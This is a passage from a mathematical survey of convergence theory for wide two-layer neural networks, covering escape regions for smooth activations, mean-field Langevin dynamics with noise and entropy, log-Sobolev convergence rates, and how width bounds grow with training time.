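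d(3 − f)/dt ≤ −(3 − f) ∫ φ(θ)² dμ

If the neurons start at the same positions with every output weight at 1, then while f is below 3, gradient flow increases both a and φ(θ) for any neuron where both are positive. The neurons that start with φ > 0 therefore keep the integral above a positive constant, and the gap between f and 3 closes exponentially fast.

Small changes in the output weights are enough. If the output weights become trainable only after the flow has stopped at f = 2.8, the weights at θ = −1 rise from 1 to 1.02 and the weights at θ = 3 rise from 1 to 1.18. The output is then 0.95·2·1.02 + 0.05·18·1.18 = 3.

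Some stationary points remain even when the output weights are trainable. If every neuron starts at a = 0 and θ = 0, neither parameter moves, and the loss stays at 4.5. If the output weights start at 0 and the positions θ are spread out, each a takes the sign of φ(θ) and |φ(θ)| never decreases, so the loss goes to 0. When all output weights start at 0, the loss fails to reach 0 only if every neuron starts exactly at one of the three zeros of φ.

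The cubic example is easier than a real network because it has only one number to fit. Even if all neurons are at θ = −1, which is the worst case without output weights, the loss goes to 0 as the output weight a rises to 1.5. With many inputs, neurons that share a single w can produce only multiples of one function, so producing other functions requires a spread of w.

Both forms of the theorem also exclude the experiment of Mei and colleagues in which an activation with a dip trapped all 800 neurons, because those neurons contributed σ(w·x) with no output weight. Without that weight, a neuron in the dip could change its contribution only by climbing out.

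### ReLU networks

ReLU neurons are 2-homogeneous, but they violate the smoothness condition. For the neuron a·max(wx, 0) with a = 1, the derivative with respect to w is x on one side of w = 0 and 0 on the other, so gradient flow has no well-defined velocity at w = 0.

Chizat and Bach avoid this problem by replacing each input weight θ_j with its signed square θ_j|θ_j|, dropping the output weight, and giving each neuron a fixed sign. The new network can represent the same functions, and each neuron's contribution is differentiable if the inputs have a density. The theorem then applies if the Sard-type condition holds. But gradient descent with this parameterization follows a different path from gradient descent on ordinary weights, so this does not settle the ordinary case.

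Wojtowytsch treats ordinary ReLU weights and requires the starting weights to satisfy a² ≤ |w|² + b². This inequality persists during training, so the input weights can vanish only when the output weight does too, which keeps the flow away from the bad points. Some mass must also start in every open cone of the region where the inequality is strict. Drawing (w, b) uniformly from the unit sphere and a uniformly from [−1, 1] satisfies both conditions. In high dimension, standard Gaussian input weights have length close to the square root of the number of inputs, so they satisfy the inequality with high probability as long as a is clearly smaller than that.

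Every finite training set violates the smoothness condition on the data, and so do data that lie in a flat lower-dimensional subspace. The condition holds for densities that fall off fast enough and for the uniform distribution on a sphere.

Under these conditions, together with a Sard-type condition, the following statements are equivalent:

- The loss converges to the lowest value that any function of the input can achieve.
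- As t → ∞, F′(μ_t) converges to a single limit, uniformly on bounded sets.

If they hold, the limit of F′(μ_t) is 0 everywhere.

This result assumes less about convergence than the 2018 theorem. It requires F′(μ_t) to converge, but not the distribution μ_t itself. Compactness already guarantees that F′(μ_t) approaches some limit along suitable sequences of times, so the assumption is only that all such sequences have the same limit. Because F′(μ_t) depends on μ_t only through the errors, the neurons can keep moving among the many distributions that give the same outputs. The result also covers targets that no distribution can represent, such as a function with a jump, where μ_t has no minimiser to converge to.

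The proof compares two estimates of the average squared weight. The loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed, so the integral of this quantity over time is at most the initial loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared distance the neurons have moved by time t is at most t times the initial loss. The average squared weight therefore grows at most linearly, and a refinement shows that its growth is slower than linear. But if F′(μ_t) had a single limit other than 0, homogeneity would make the average squared weight grow exponentially, as in step 3 above, which contradicts this bound.

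The Sard-type condition is a riskier assumption here than for smooth neurons. Wojtowytsch proves it for two-dimensional inputs and gives evidence that it may fail in dimension eight and above. Without this condition or mass in every cone, a weaker equivalence still holds, namely that the loss converges to its lowest value exactly when F′(μ_t) converges to 0. No one knows whether F′(μ_t) generally has a single limit, or how to check this before training.

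In the three-point example, an infinitely wide network with mass in every cone and small weights that satisfy a² ≥ |w|² + b² converges to the least-squares line. Spreading each point into a narrow cloud restores the data condition. If the Sard-type condition also holds, no infinitely wide network with mass in every cone can then converge to that line, however narrow the clouds are. The time the network takes to leave the line presumably grows without limit as the clouds shrink, though no theorem here confirms this.

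### Escape regions for smooth activations

Neither form of the 2018 theorem applies to activations such as the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) and the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU, also called Swish), which many current networks use and which are neither bounded nor exactly homogeneous. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. Both are smooth curves close to ReLU. Petit and colleagues extend the argument to these activations and to networks with several outputs, where a has one entry per output. Each neuron's contribution is linear in a, so F′(μ)(a, w) is the inner product of a with a vector g(w). They require a convex loss and a bounded, Lipschitz derivative of the neuron function with respect to w, and they do not include a penalty.

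An escape region for a distribution μ is a set A of parameter values that contains an open set and has the following property. As long as μ_t stays within some small Wasserstein distance of μ, every neuron that is in A at the outset keeps F′(μ_t) ≤ −η at its own position, for a fixed η > 0. Because F′ is linear in a, the neuron's output weight obeys

d/dt (½|a|²) = −F′(μ_t)(a, w) ≥ η

so |a|² grows at least as fast as 2ηt.

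Their main criterion is that a flow that converges in W₂ ends at a global minimiser if it starts with full support and every distribution that is not a global minimiser has an escape region. Suppose the flow converged to a μ that is not a global minimiser. From some time t₀ on, μ_t would be close enough to μ for its escape region A to work. The flow moves the neurons by a continuous, invertible map, so the support is still full at t₀ and a positive share of the neurons is in A. The average of |a|² over all neurons would then grow without limit, which contradicts convergence in W₂ because that keeps the average bounded.

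Full support here means that the initial distribution has mass near every value of a as well as of w. This is more than the 2018 theorem requires, and Petit and colleagues do not expect it to be necessary. But their result allows initial distributions with unbounded support, such as the Gaussian weights practitioners use, which the original 2018 statement excludes.

The difficult part is keeping a neuron inside its escape region. The velocity of w is proportional to |a|, so when a is large, w moves fast and could leave the set where F′ is negative. Petit and colleagues solve this in three ways.

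| Construction | Neurons in the escape region | Outputs | Activations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded activation | Large a, and w where g(w) is below a negative level | One | Sigmoid, tanh, softsign |
| Non-degenerate maximum | Large a, and w near the best position for the direction of a | Any number | Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus, logsigmoid |
| Homogeneous at large scale | Large a and large w, with lengths in a bounded ratio | Any number | GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus, logsigmoid |

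The construction for bounded activations repairs the proof of the 2018 output-weight form. That proof used a single lower bound for the slope of g along the whole boundary of the region where g is below a negative level. No such bound exists if the region extends to infinity, because a sigmoid neuron saturates there, so g approaches a limit in each direction and its slope shrinks roughly like 1/|w|. A small change in μ could then reverse the slope of g far out and let neurons leave the region. Petit and colleagues also assume that a small change in μ alters the slope by an amount that stays small even when multiplied by |w|, and they verify this for the networks they consider.

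With several outputs, the output weights form a vector a, whose direction v = a/|a| can turn during training, whereas the sign of a single output weight stays fixed once the weight is large. The useful values of w change as v turns. For each v in some range, the non-degenerate construction therefore picks a strict local minimum Θ(v) of the function w ↦ v·g(w), and the escape region is a tube around these minima. Inside the tube, the slope of this function pulls w back to Θ(v) at a speed proportional to |a|, while the turning of v moves Θ(v) at a speed proportional to 1/|a|, so w stays in the tube once |a| is large enough.

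Such a tube exists whenever |g(w)|² has a local maximum with an invertible Hessian. Unlike the condition in Wojtowytsch's theorem for ReLU, this condition permits finite training sets. But it must hold for every non-optimal distribution at which the flow might end. It can fail, for instance, if |g(w)|² approaches its largest value only as w goes to infinity.

The remaining construction uses the fact that GELU and SiLU are close to ReLU when the input is large. SiLU, for example, differs from ReLU by at most 0.28, which is negligible for large inputs. If a and w are both long, F′(μ)(a, w) is therefore close to |a||w| times a function h of the two directions. In the escape region, h is below a fixed negative level, and both lengths grow, each at a speed proportional to the other. The shorter one therefore grows faster in relative terms, which keeps their ratio bounded and limits the motion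 of both directions. For two-layer networks, this construction needs inputs with a density, so it does not directly cover a finite training set. The two constructions that apply to GELU and SiLU therefore need different assumptions, one about the shape of g and the other about the data.

Most of these results still require a Sard-type condition. The contribution of a smooth neuron to a single input usually satisfies it, but g averages such contributions over all the data, and Petit and colleagues write that it is unclear how to guarantee a regular level for the average. GELU and SiLU dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, but this does not affect the results because the output weight gives each neuron another way to grow.

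### The assumption that the flow converges

These theorems all identify where a flow ends if it converges, but none of them proves that it converges. A flow can fail to converge in two ways. The weights may grow without limit, as they do with the logistic loss on perfectly classified data, and then the assumption of convergence in W₂ is false. Wojtowytsch checks this case separately and finds that the loss still goes to 0 exactly when F′(μ_t) does. The neurons may also stay in a bounded region but keep moving forever. Chizat and Bach cite an example of an ordinary gradient flow that does this.

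They reply that such behaviour is unexpected and "in some sense adversarial", though they could not exclude it under interesting assumptions. They also weaken the assumption. In the 2-homogeneous form, they need only assume that the measure ν on the sphere converges, so the lengths of individual neurons may keep changing as long as the total in each direction settles.

Proving convergence usually requires a Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat a function can be near its stationary points. Some such inequalities are known for flows in Wasserstein space, but Chizat and Bach knew of no general result for losses that are not displacement convex. Petit and colleagues still assume convergence in W₂ in their newer work. They mention a general principle that gives conditions for Wasserstein gradient flows to approach the set of stationary points, but nobody has yet applied it to neural networks.

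The theorems also give no convergence rate. In step 3 of the proof, the mass in K grows like e^{2|v|t}, but the proof gives no lower bound on s, the share of the mass that is in K when the growth starts. This mass takes a time of about ln(1/s)/(2|v|) to become noticeable, and both s and |v| can be extremely small. Bach and Chizat acknowledge that they cannot bound the training time, and that their bound on the width needed to follow the infinite-width flow is exponential in t.

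Chizat and Bach present their theorem as a first consistency result for a method already in use, and they point to experiments that required only modest width. With two-dimensional Gaussian inputs and labels from a ReLU network of four neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. Bach and Chizat ran similar tests with 100-dimensional inputs and a teacher network of ten neurons, using 30 random trials at each width. The share of trials that ended with a loss below 0.001 rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond ten. These networks used ordinary ReLU weights, and each training step used fresh examples, so the data were in effect a smooth Gaussian distribution rather than a finite training set.

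## Adding noise makes the minimiser unique

The convergence theorems for noiseless training assume that the starting weights cover every direction and that the flow converges. Adding Gaussian noise to every training step makes both assumptions unnecessary. With noise and weight decay, the objective has exactly one minimiser, and the distribution of neurons converges to it from almost any start. However, this minimiser does not quite minimise the original loss, and convergence can be extremely slow.

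### Noisy gradient descent

Noisy gradient descent with weight decay updates each neuron by

θ_i ← θ_i − η(m∇_{θ_i}F_m + λθ_i) + √(2ητ) Z_i

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight decay strength, Z_i is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussians, and the temperature τ sets the noise strength. Mei and colleagues use the inverse temperature β = 1/τ and stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step.

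For many neurons and small steps, the distribution of neurons follows the mean-field Langevin dynamics:

∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t∇P_{μ_t}) + τΔμ_t,  P_μ(u) = F′(μ)(u) + (λ/2)|u|²

P_μ is the first variation with the weight-decay penalty added. The new term τΔμ describes diffusion, the spreading of many particles that each move at random. Since Δμ = div(μ∇log μ), the distribution changes exactly as if every neuron had the velocity

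−∇P_μ − τ∇log μ

The second part points from crowded regions of parameter space to emptier ones. Each neuron moves erratically, but together they behave like a fluid under pressure. This flow is steepest descent in the Wasserstein distance W₂ for the objective

F_τ(μ) = F(μ) + (λ/2)∫|θ|² dμ + τ∫ μ log μ dθ

The last term is the entropy regularisation, which is low for spread-out distributions and infinite for any distribution with a point mass. Every finite network is a collection of point masses, so μ in F_τ has to be the probability distribution from which the random neurons are drawn, not the list of their current positions.

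### One minimiser

The lifted risk is flat between any two distributions that give the same outputs, and the entropy term removes this flatness. For the squared loss, the second derivative along a mixture μ_s of two densities is

d²F_τ(μ_s)/ds² = 𝔼[(f_{μ₁} − f_{μ₀})²] + τ∫ (μ₁ − μ₀)²/μ_s dθ

The second term is positive unless μ₀ and μ₁ are the same distribution, so the objective is strictly convex and has at most one minimiser. Weight decay ensures that a minimiser exists. Without it, the entropy term could decrease without limit as the neurons spread out over an unbounded space.

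At the minimiser μ*, moving a little mass from one place to another must not change F_τ to first order. This means that P_{μ*}(u) + τ log μ*(u) has the same value everywhere, and solving for the density gives

μ*(u) = (1/Z) exp(−P_{μ*}(u)/τ)

with a constant Z that makes the total mass 1. In physics this is a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. The equation is self-consistent, since μ* also appears on the right-hand side through the network's errors.

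Without noise, the neurons of an optimal network sit only where the first variation is lowest. With noise, there are neurons everywhere, and their density falls by a factor of e each time P increases by τ. This rule also determines how the mass spreads over interchangeable ReLU neurons. The neurons (a, w) = (2, 1), (1, 2) and (4, ½) make the same contribution and have the same F′, so their densities can differ only because of weight decay. The density is equal at the first two, and at (4, ½) it is e^{−5.6λ/τ} times that value.

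### Why the traps disappear

Under the noisy flow, the objective falls at the rate

dF_τ(μ_t)/dt = −∫ |∇P_{μ_t} + τ∇log μ_t|² dμ_t

As before, the flow stops when the velocity is zero wherever there are neurons. Diffusion gives the distribution a positive density over the whole parameter space as soon as the flow starts, so the velocity at a stationary point must be zero everywhere. P_μ + τ log μ is then constant, which is the Gibbs equation, so the only stationary point is the global minimiser. The neurons also cannot gather on a few points in the limit, as they can in the noiseless flow, because the entropy term would become infinite.

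With noise, neurons still move continuously, but a few at a time can move uphill, so none stays in the same valley forever.

Mei and colleagues turned this argument into two theorems. They assume a bounded neuron function, smooth potentials V and U, and a weight-decay strength between two fixed positive bounds. If F_τ is finite at the starting density, the noisy flow converges to the unique minimiser. The penalised risk of that minimiser exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most C·D/β, where D is the number of parameters per neuron and C does not depend on D or β.

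Their other theorem covers finite networks trained by noisy stochastic gradient descent. For any tolerance there is a β proportional to D and a training time T after which, with high probability, the loss is within that tolerance of the lowest penalised risk. T does not depend on the width once the network is wide enough, but the required width grows exponentially with T. The proof suggests that T is generally exponential in D. Mei and colleagues add that T stays bounded in some examples and is exponential in others.

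The proof shows that F_τ keeps falling until the velocity vanishes, but it gives no rate. Later work at first obtained rates only for strong noise.

### From slopes to values

Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently proved exponential convergence at any positive temperature. Both proofs use a log-Sobolev inequality to relate the gradient of F′(μ), which drives the neurons, to the values of F′(μ), which bound the excess loss.

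The inequality uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ|ν) = ∫ log(μ/ν) dμ, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are equal. A distribution ν satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ > 0 if, for every μ,

KL(μ|ν) ≤ (1/2ρ) ∫ |∇log(μ/ν)|² dμ

So if the slope of log(μ/ν) is small on average, μ must be close to ν. A Gaussian with variance s² has ρ = 1/s². For a distribution with two well-separated peaks, ρ is very small. If μ has the same two peaks as ν but the wrong share of mass in each, log(μ/ν) is constant on each peak and changes only in the valley between them, which holds little mass. The right-hand integral is then almost zero even though μ and ν differ a lot.

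The proof compares μ_t with the distribution μ̂_t proportional to exp(−P_{μ_t}/τ), which Nitanda and colleagues call the proximal Gibbs distribution. It is the Gibbs distribution for the network's current errors, and it equals μ_t only when μ_t is the minimiser.

1. The velocity of the neurons is −τ∇log(μ_t/μ̂_t), so F_τ falls at the rate τ²∫|∇log(μ_t/μ̂_t)|² dμ_t.
2. If every μ̂_t satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ, this rate is at least 2ρτ²·KL(μ_t|μ̂_t).
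3. By mixture convexity, F(μ*) ≥ F(μ_t) + ∫F′(μ_t) d(μ* − μ_t). Adding the penalty and entropy terms to both sides and rearranging gives F_τ(μ_t) − F_τ(μ*) ≤ τ·KL(μ_t|μ̂_t).

Together these steps show that the excess falls at a rate of at least 2τρ times its current size, so

F_τ(μ_t) − F_τ(μ*) ≤ e^{−2τρt} (F_τ(μ_0) − F_τ(μ*))

The result does not require displacement convexity. Chizat also shows that KL(μ_t|μ*) and the Wasserstein distance to μ* shrink exponentially, so the distribution of neurons converges to the single distribution μ*.

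Nitanda and colleagues prove the same kind of convergence for training in discrete steps, up to an error proportional to the step size. They also show how to measure progress without knowing the minimum when the training set is finite. In that case, minimising F_τ has a companion maximisation problem whose value never exceeds the minimum. The gap between the two values is exactly τ·KL(μ|μ̂), which can be estimated during training. In an experiment with 1,000 examples in five dimensions and a network of 1,000 tanh neurons, the two values were close by the end of training.

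### What the noise costs

The minimiser of F_τ has a higher loss than the best distribution, and this bias grows with the temperature. Chizat estimates the bias by replacing each neuron of a best distribution with a Gaussian cloud of width σ. The clouds raise the loss by an amount proportional to σ², and their entropy term is at most about τD·log(1/σ). Setting σ² proportional to τ balances the two and gives a bias that vanishes like τ log(1/τ) as τ goes to zero.

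Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but also the guaranteed rate. Chizat bounds ρ by starting from the weight-decay penalty, which on its own gives a Gaussian with ρ = λ/τ. The loss adds a bounded term to the exponent. A standard result says that if this term varies by at most some amount A, ρ shrinks by at most a factor e^{−A}. With the logistic loss and a neuron function bounded by K, this gives

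ρ ≥ (λ/τ) e^{−2K/τ}

The guaranteed rate 2τρ is then 2λe^{−2K/τ}. With K = 1 and λ = 0.01, the excess is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of e within 370 units of time at τ = 1, but only within 24 billion units at τ = 0.1. By Mei and colleagues' bound, keeping the bias below a fixed tolerance requires τ to fall like 1/D as the dimension D grows, so the guaranteed time grows exponentially in D.

Chizat also notes that the proof does not explain why noiseless training often works, because it depends entirely on the noise, and that its conditions exclude ordinary ReLU networks with trainable output weights. The neuron function in those networks is neither bounded nor smooth. The theorem does apply to neurons that compute (θ·x)², which are unbounded, if the weight decay is strong enough.

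Chizat's remaining concern is that the entropy term may make the trained network predict worse. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, give an example where it does not. Their inputs are Gaussian, the target depends on M hidden directions, and the neurons' input weights lie on a sphere. Although the entropy term penalises concentration, the minimiser concentrates in spikes near the hidden directions when the temperature is below a threshold of order 1. With N examples in d dimensions, the prediction error is of order Md/N up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The result requires an activation that matches the non-linearity in the target.

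### The cubic example with noise

In the cubic example, where φ(θ) = θ³ − 3θ and the target output is 3, no Gibbs distribution exists on the whole line, because φ grows faster than any quadratic penalty. So let θ stay in [−3, 3], with neurons reflected at the ends, and drop the weight decay. (Shang and colleagues prove convergence of the noisy flow on bounded regions of this kind.) The objective is

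½(f − 3)² + τ∫ μ log μ dθ

and its minimiser is proportional to exp((3 − f)φ(θ)/τ). Write c = (3 − f)/τ. Then c has to satisfy

average of φ under the density proportional to e^{cφ} = 3 − τc

The left side increases with c because its derivative is the variance of φ, and the right side decreases, so the equation has exactly one solution. The last column of the table below is about escape from the trap at θ = −1.

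| Temperature τ | Output f at the minimiser | Loss ½(f − 3)² | exp(4/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.34 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.003 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 2.98 | 0.0002 | 9 million |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The bias is small here because a spread-out distribution can produce the right output. At τ = 1, c is 0.08. The density has a low bump at −1 and is 18 times as high at 3 as at −3. About 46% of the neurons lie above θ = 1. As τ goes to zero, c tends to 0.082 and the loss tends to 0. The minimiser of the noisy objective thus approaches the highest-entropy distribution among the infinitely many that have zero loss on the interval.

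If all neurons start at −1, where the noiseless flow is stuck with f = 2, the first variation is −φ, which rises from −2 at θ = −1 to 2 at θ = 1. A neuron has to cross this barrier of height 4 by chance, which by the classical estimate takes a time of order exp(4/τ) (last column of the table). Two corrections change only the constant factor. The noise spreads the neurons around −1, which lowers the output and raises the barrier by about 2τ, but only a modest share of the neurons has to cross before the output is close to 3.

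Convergence is much faster close to the minimiser. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, prove that the rate there is at least 2τ times the Poincaré constant of the minimiser. The Poincaré inequality is weaker than the log-Sobolev inequality, so its constant is at least as large as ρ. In the cubic example, the minimiser's density has no deep valley, and its Poincaré constant is roughly a quarter, close to that of the uniform distribution. If the theorem carries over to an interval with reflecting ends, a small deviation from the minimiser at τ = 0.25 decays within about ten units of time, compared with the millions needed to escape the trap at −1.

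### Targets that depend on few directions

If the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension, it matters which dimension is meant. In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024) study targets that depend on the d-dimensional input x only through its components along k unknown directions, where k is fixed and much smaller than d. They use noisy gradient descent with weight decay to train a network of smooth, bounded ReLU-like neurons with fixed output weights on a finite sample.

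The relevant quantity is an effective dimension d_eff, the total variance of the input divided by its average variance along the k directions. If the input varies equally in all directions, d_eff = d. If one direction has about d^γ times the variance of the others, with γ at most 1, and the target depends strongly on it, d_eff is of order d^{1−γ}. With d = 10,000 and γ = ½, that is about 100.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, a number of examples proportional to d_eff is enough to bring the prediction error close to its lowest possible value. An earlier general bound for such targets required about d^{(k+3)/2} examples. But the bounds on the width and the number of training steps are exponential in d_eff, so they are manageable only if d_eff is very small, for example if it grows like a power of log d.

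The training method receives no information about the structure of the data, yet the computation it needs depends on d_eff, not d. One could instead place neurons on a fixed grid in parameter space and train only their output weights, which is an ordinary convex problem. But the computation needed would then be exponential in d, unless the grid was chosen using the structure of the data.

The need for exponential computation is partly a limitation of the proof method, since the log-Sobolev constant is exponentially small in β in the worst case. But for some targets in this class, a known lower bound implies that statistical query algorithms, a broad type that uses the data only through approximate averages, cannot learn from about d examples without exponential computation.

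### Ways round the exponential cost

To avoid a small log-Sobolev constant, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also restrict the input weights to a sphere in d dimensions. The sphere's curvature grows in proportion to d and can compensate for the valleys that the loss creates. As long as β is below a threshold proportional to d, the log-Sobolev constant has no exponential factor, and the time their theorem requires falls as d grows.

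This works only if a distribution fairly close to uniform on the sphere fits the data well. When a teacher network generates the labels, this holds if the teacher's neurons cover all directions evenly enough. The condition excludes targets that depend on a fixed number of directions, so the sphere result does not yet help with the problem in the previous section.

Another approach is annealing, which starts with strong noise and lowers the temperature τ during training. Chizat proves that if τ falls like α/log t, with a large enough constant α, the loss converges to the minimum of the original objective without the entropy term. The excess loss is at most of order log log t/log t, a very slow rate, because reaching temperature τ takes time e^{α/τ}. In general the temperature cannot fall faster, since convergence fails if α is too small, even when the neurons do not interact.

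Particular problems may allow much faster cooling. In the cubic example, suppose that all neurons start at −1 and train at τ = 10 for a few units of time. The barrier has little effect at this temperature, so the neurons spread out until about 44% of them are above θ = 1. If the noise then stops, the noiseless flow takes the loss to 0, because on this interval that requires only 6.25% of the neurons to be above 1.

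Chizat ran a similar experiment on a related convex problem, in which 50 moving points had to match 10 fixed target points on a two-dimensional torus. The temperature fell like 1/t, faster than the theorem allows, and the noise stopped after 800 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the noisy method reached a lower loss than noiseless gradient descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima.

*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (2024) proves that lowering the temperature in stages quickly brings the loss within a fixed percentage of its minimum, provided the parameters lie on a compact manifold and the minimum is above zero. The number of stages grows only logarithmically as the minimum gets smaller.

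*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) avoids log-Sobolev constants. It studies finite networks with any fixed number of layers, smooth activations and the usual scaling of the weights, trained on n examples. The proof uses the fact that, under the noisy dynamics, the distribution of the weights never moves too far, in a statistical sense, from the Gaussian it starts from. An event that is very unlikely at the start therefore remains unlikely throughout training. The paper applies this to the event that the network's gradients on different examples become nearly dependent, which would slow training.

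The expected loss then falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature, to a floor proportional to 1/β. For networks with one hidden layer, the floor is of order n/β, and the width must be at least of order βn, up to logarithmic factors. Bringing the floor below a fixed level therefore requires β of order n and width of order n². If the noise stops after a certain time and training continues by gradient flow, such a network reaches zero loss with probability close to 1, provided that the input dimension is small compared with √n.

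In experiments by Tsipory and colleagues, the gradients changed substantially during noisy training, so the networks did not behave like linear models with frozen features. But the researchers could not extend their proof to the mean-field scaling, so the result does not remove the need for an exponential amount of computation there.

*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) proves its main guarantee for networks with a noise level inversely proportional to the number of parameters. For any tolerance, there is a single training time after which every sufficiently wide network is, with high probability, within that tolerance of its lowest loss. The proof relies on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition near the starting weights, meaning that the squared slope of the loss is at least a fixed positive multiple of the amount by which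 the loss exceeds its minimum.

### Rates that do not depend on the width

The exponential convergence rate proved by Nitanda and colleagues and by Chizat holds for infinitely many neurons. Mei and colleagues' bound on the difference between a finite network and this limit grows exponentially with training time, with or without noise, so it is of little use when training takes a long time. Noisy training may allow a better bound, because the effect of earlier states fades as the flow approaches the unique minimiser, and small errors due to finite width should not accumulate.

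For m neurons, noisy gradient flow is an ordinary random process in the space of all the weights, and its long-run distribution has a density proportional to

exp(−(m/τ)F_m − (λ/2τ) Σ_i |θ_i|²)

If this joint distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, training converges at a rate given by the inequality's constant. But the loss appears in the exponent with a factor m, so the estimate Chizat used for a single neuron would give a constant that is exponentially small in m. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) shows that one constant holds for every number of neurons because the loss is mixture convex.

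*Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) gives a bound with two parts. The best values for m neurons and for infinite width differ by at most C/m. The remaining error shrinks exponentially at a rate that does not depend on m, up to an error from the step size. The known lower bound for this rate is still exponentially small at low temperature, with an exponent that contains terms of order 1/(τλ) and 1/(τ²λ³). In earlier bounds that hold for all training times, the finite-width error itself was inversely proportional to the log-Sobolev constant, so the bound on that error could be exponentially large at low temperature.

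*Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) estimates how closely a few neurons in a finite network follow the infinite-width limit. Under stronger assumptions, the estimate holds uniformly over all training times. The starting distribution only needs tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and need not satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, because the diffusion produces a distribution that satisfies one after some time.

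## How long training takes and how wide the network must be

Noise makes a finite network's early deviations from the infinite-width flow fade. Without noise, these deviations can grow, so the width needed to stay close to the flow depends on how long the network trains. The training time depends on how fast the flow lowers the loss.

### Following the flow with finitely many neurons

The neurons of a finite network start as m random draws from the flow's starting distribution μ₀, so the network initially differs a little from the flow. To track this difference, proofs pair each neuron with a reference neuron that starts at the same place. The reference neuron descends the first variation F′(μ_t) of the infinite-width flow, while the real neuron descends that of the finite network. The infinite-width flow does not depend on the random draws, so the reference neurons do not influence one another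 and remain independent draws from μ_t. Their average output differs from the flow's output by order 1/√m.

The real neurons do influence one another. Let Δ_i be the displacement of neuron i from its reference. It starts at 0, but sampling error changes the neurons' velocities by some amount ε of order √(D/m), where D is the number of parameters per neuron. If displacements of size 1 change a neuron's velocity by at most L, the largest displacement grows at a rate of at most L times its size, plus ε. After time t it is at most

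ε(e^{Lt} − 1)/L

Probability theorists call this kind of result propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. The neurons start out independent, and in a wide network they stay nearly independent for some time.

Mei and colleagues prove a bound of this form for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. They assume a bounded neuron function, bounded labels, and slopes of V and U that are bounded and change at a bounded rate. With a step size of about 1/m, the network's loss stays within about

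C e^{CT} √(D/m)

of the flow's loss up to time T, with high probability and up to a logarithmic term. The constant C depends only on the bounds in the assumptions.

The square root is harmless, since the required width grows only in proportion to D. The exponential is the problem. Suppose that C = 1 and D = 100, and that the two losses may differ by 0.1:

| Training time T | Factor e^T | Neurons needed | Training steps needed |
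|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 220 million | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | 4.9 trillion | 49 trillion |

Mei and colleagues do not expect a better bound at this level of generality, because their theorem also covers unstable flows. Where F′(μ_t) curves downwards with curvature k, as it does around θ = 1 in the cubic example, the distance between two nearby neurons grows like e^{kt}. An initial error of 1/√m therefore reaches a fixed size after a time of about ln(m)/(2k). With k = 1, a million neurons follow the flow for about 7 units of time, and a trillion neurons for about 14.

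Real networks often depend much less on width. Chewi, Rigollet and Yan (2025), in *Gaussian mixture layers for neural networks*, write that approximating the infinite-width flow often requires a prohibitively large width. But when they trained two-layer ReLU networks on two sets of 60,000 small images, the test error was almost the same with 100, 500 and 1,000 neurons. The similar errors show that the differences between the networks mattered little for this task, but not that the neurons followed the same flow.

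### Polynomial width for longer training

Three later results avoid the exponential dependence by assuming more about the problem. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) and *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) study targets that depend on a single unknown direction in a d-dimensional input. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) allows any target on which the infinite-width flow converges fast enough. The widths and sample sizes below omit logarithmic factors.

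| Result | Target | Training time | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Unknown even polynomial of degree 4 in one direction | Order log d | d^4.05 | d^3.1 |
| Glasgow and colleagues | The neurons' own activation, applied to one direction | Order d^{(k−2)/2}, with k ≥ 4 | d^{13k} | d^{11k} |
| Glasgow and Bruna | Any target on which the flow's excess loss falls faster than t⁻² | Unlimited | Polynomial in d and 1/accuracy | Polynomial in d and 1/accuracy |

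Mahankali and colleagues study inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere. The output weights are fixed, and each neuron is a unit vector u that contributes σ(u·x), where σ is also a polynomial of degree 4. Because the training time T is of order log d, the factor e^{CT} is a power of d, but its exponent depends on the unknown constant C. With a loose constant, the analysis would require more examples than kernel methods, which predict from fixed similarities between inputs and need about d⁴ examples here.

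Mahankali and colleagues therefore bound the growth of the error, meaning the neurons' displacements, by the growth of the signal, meaning their alignments with the unknown direction. This keeps the exponent small. The alignments start near 1/√d, and almost all of them grow by the same factor in the first phase of training. The theorem needs restrictions on the coefficients of the target and the activation, and it guarantees a loss of order 1/(log log d)² rather than zero. For a million input dimensions, that is about 1/7 before constants.

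Glasgow and colleagues go beyond logarithmic time by following each neuron's error separately:

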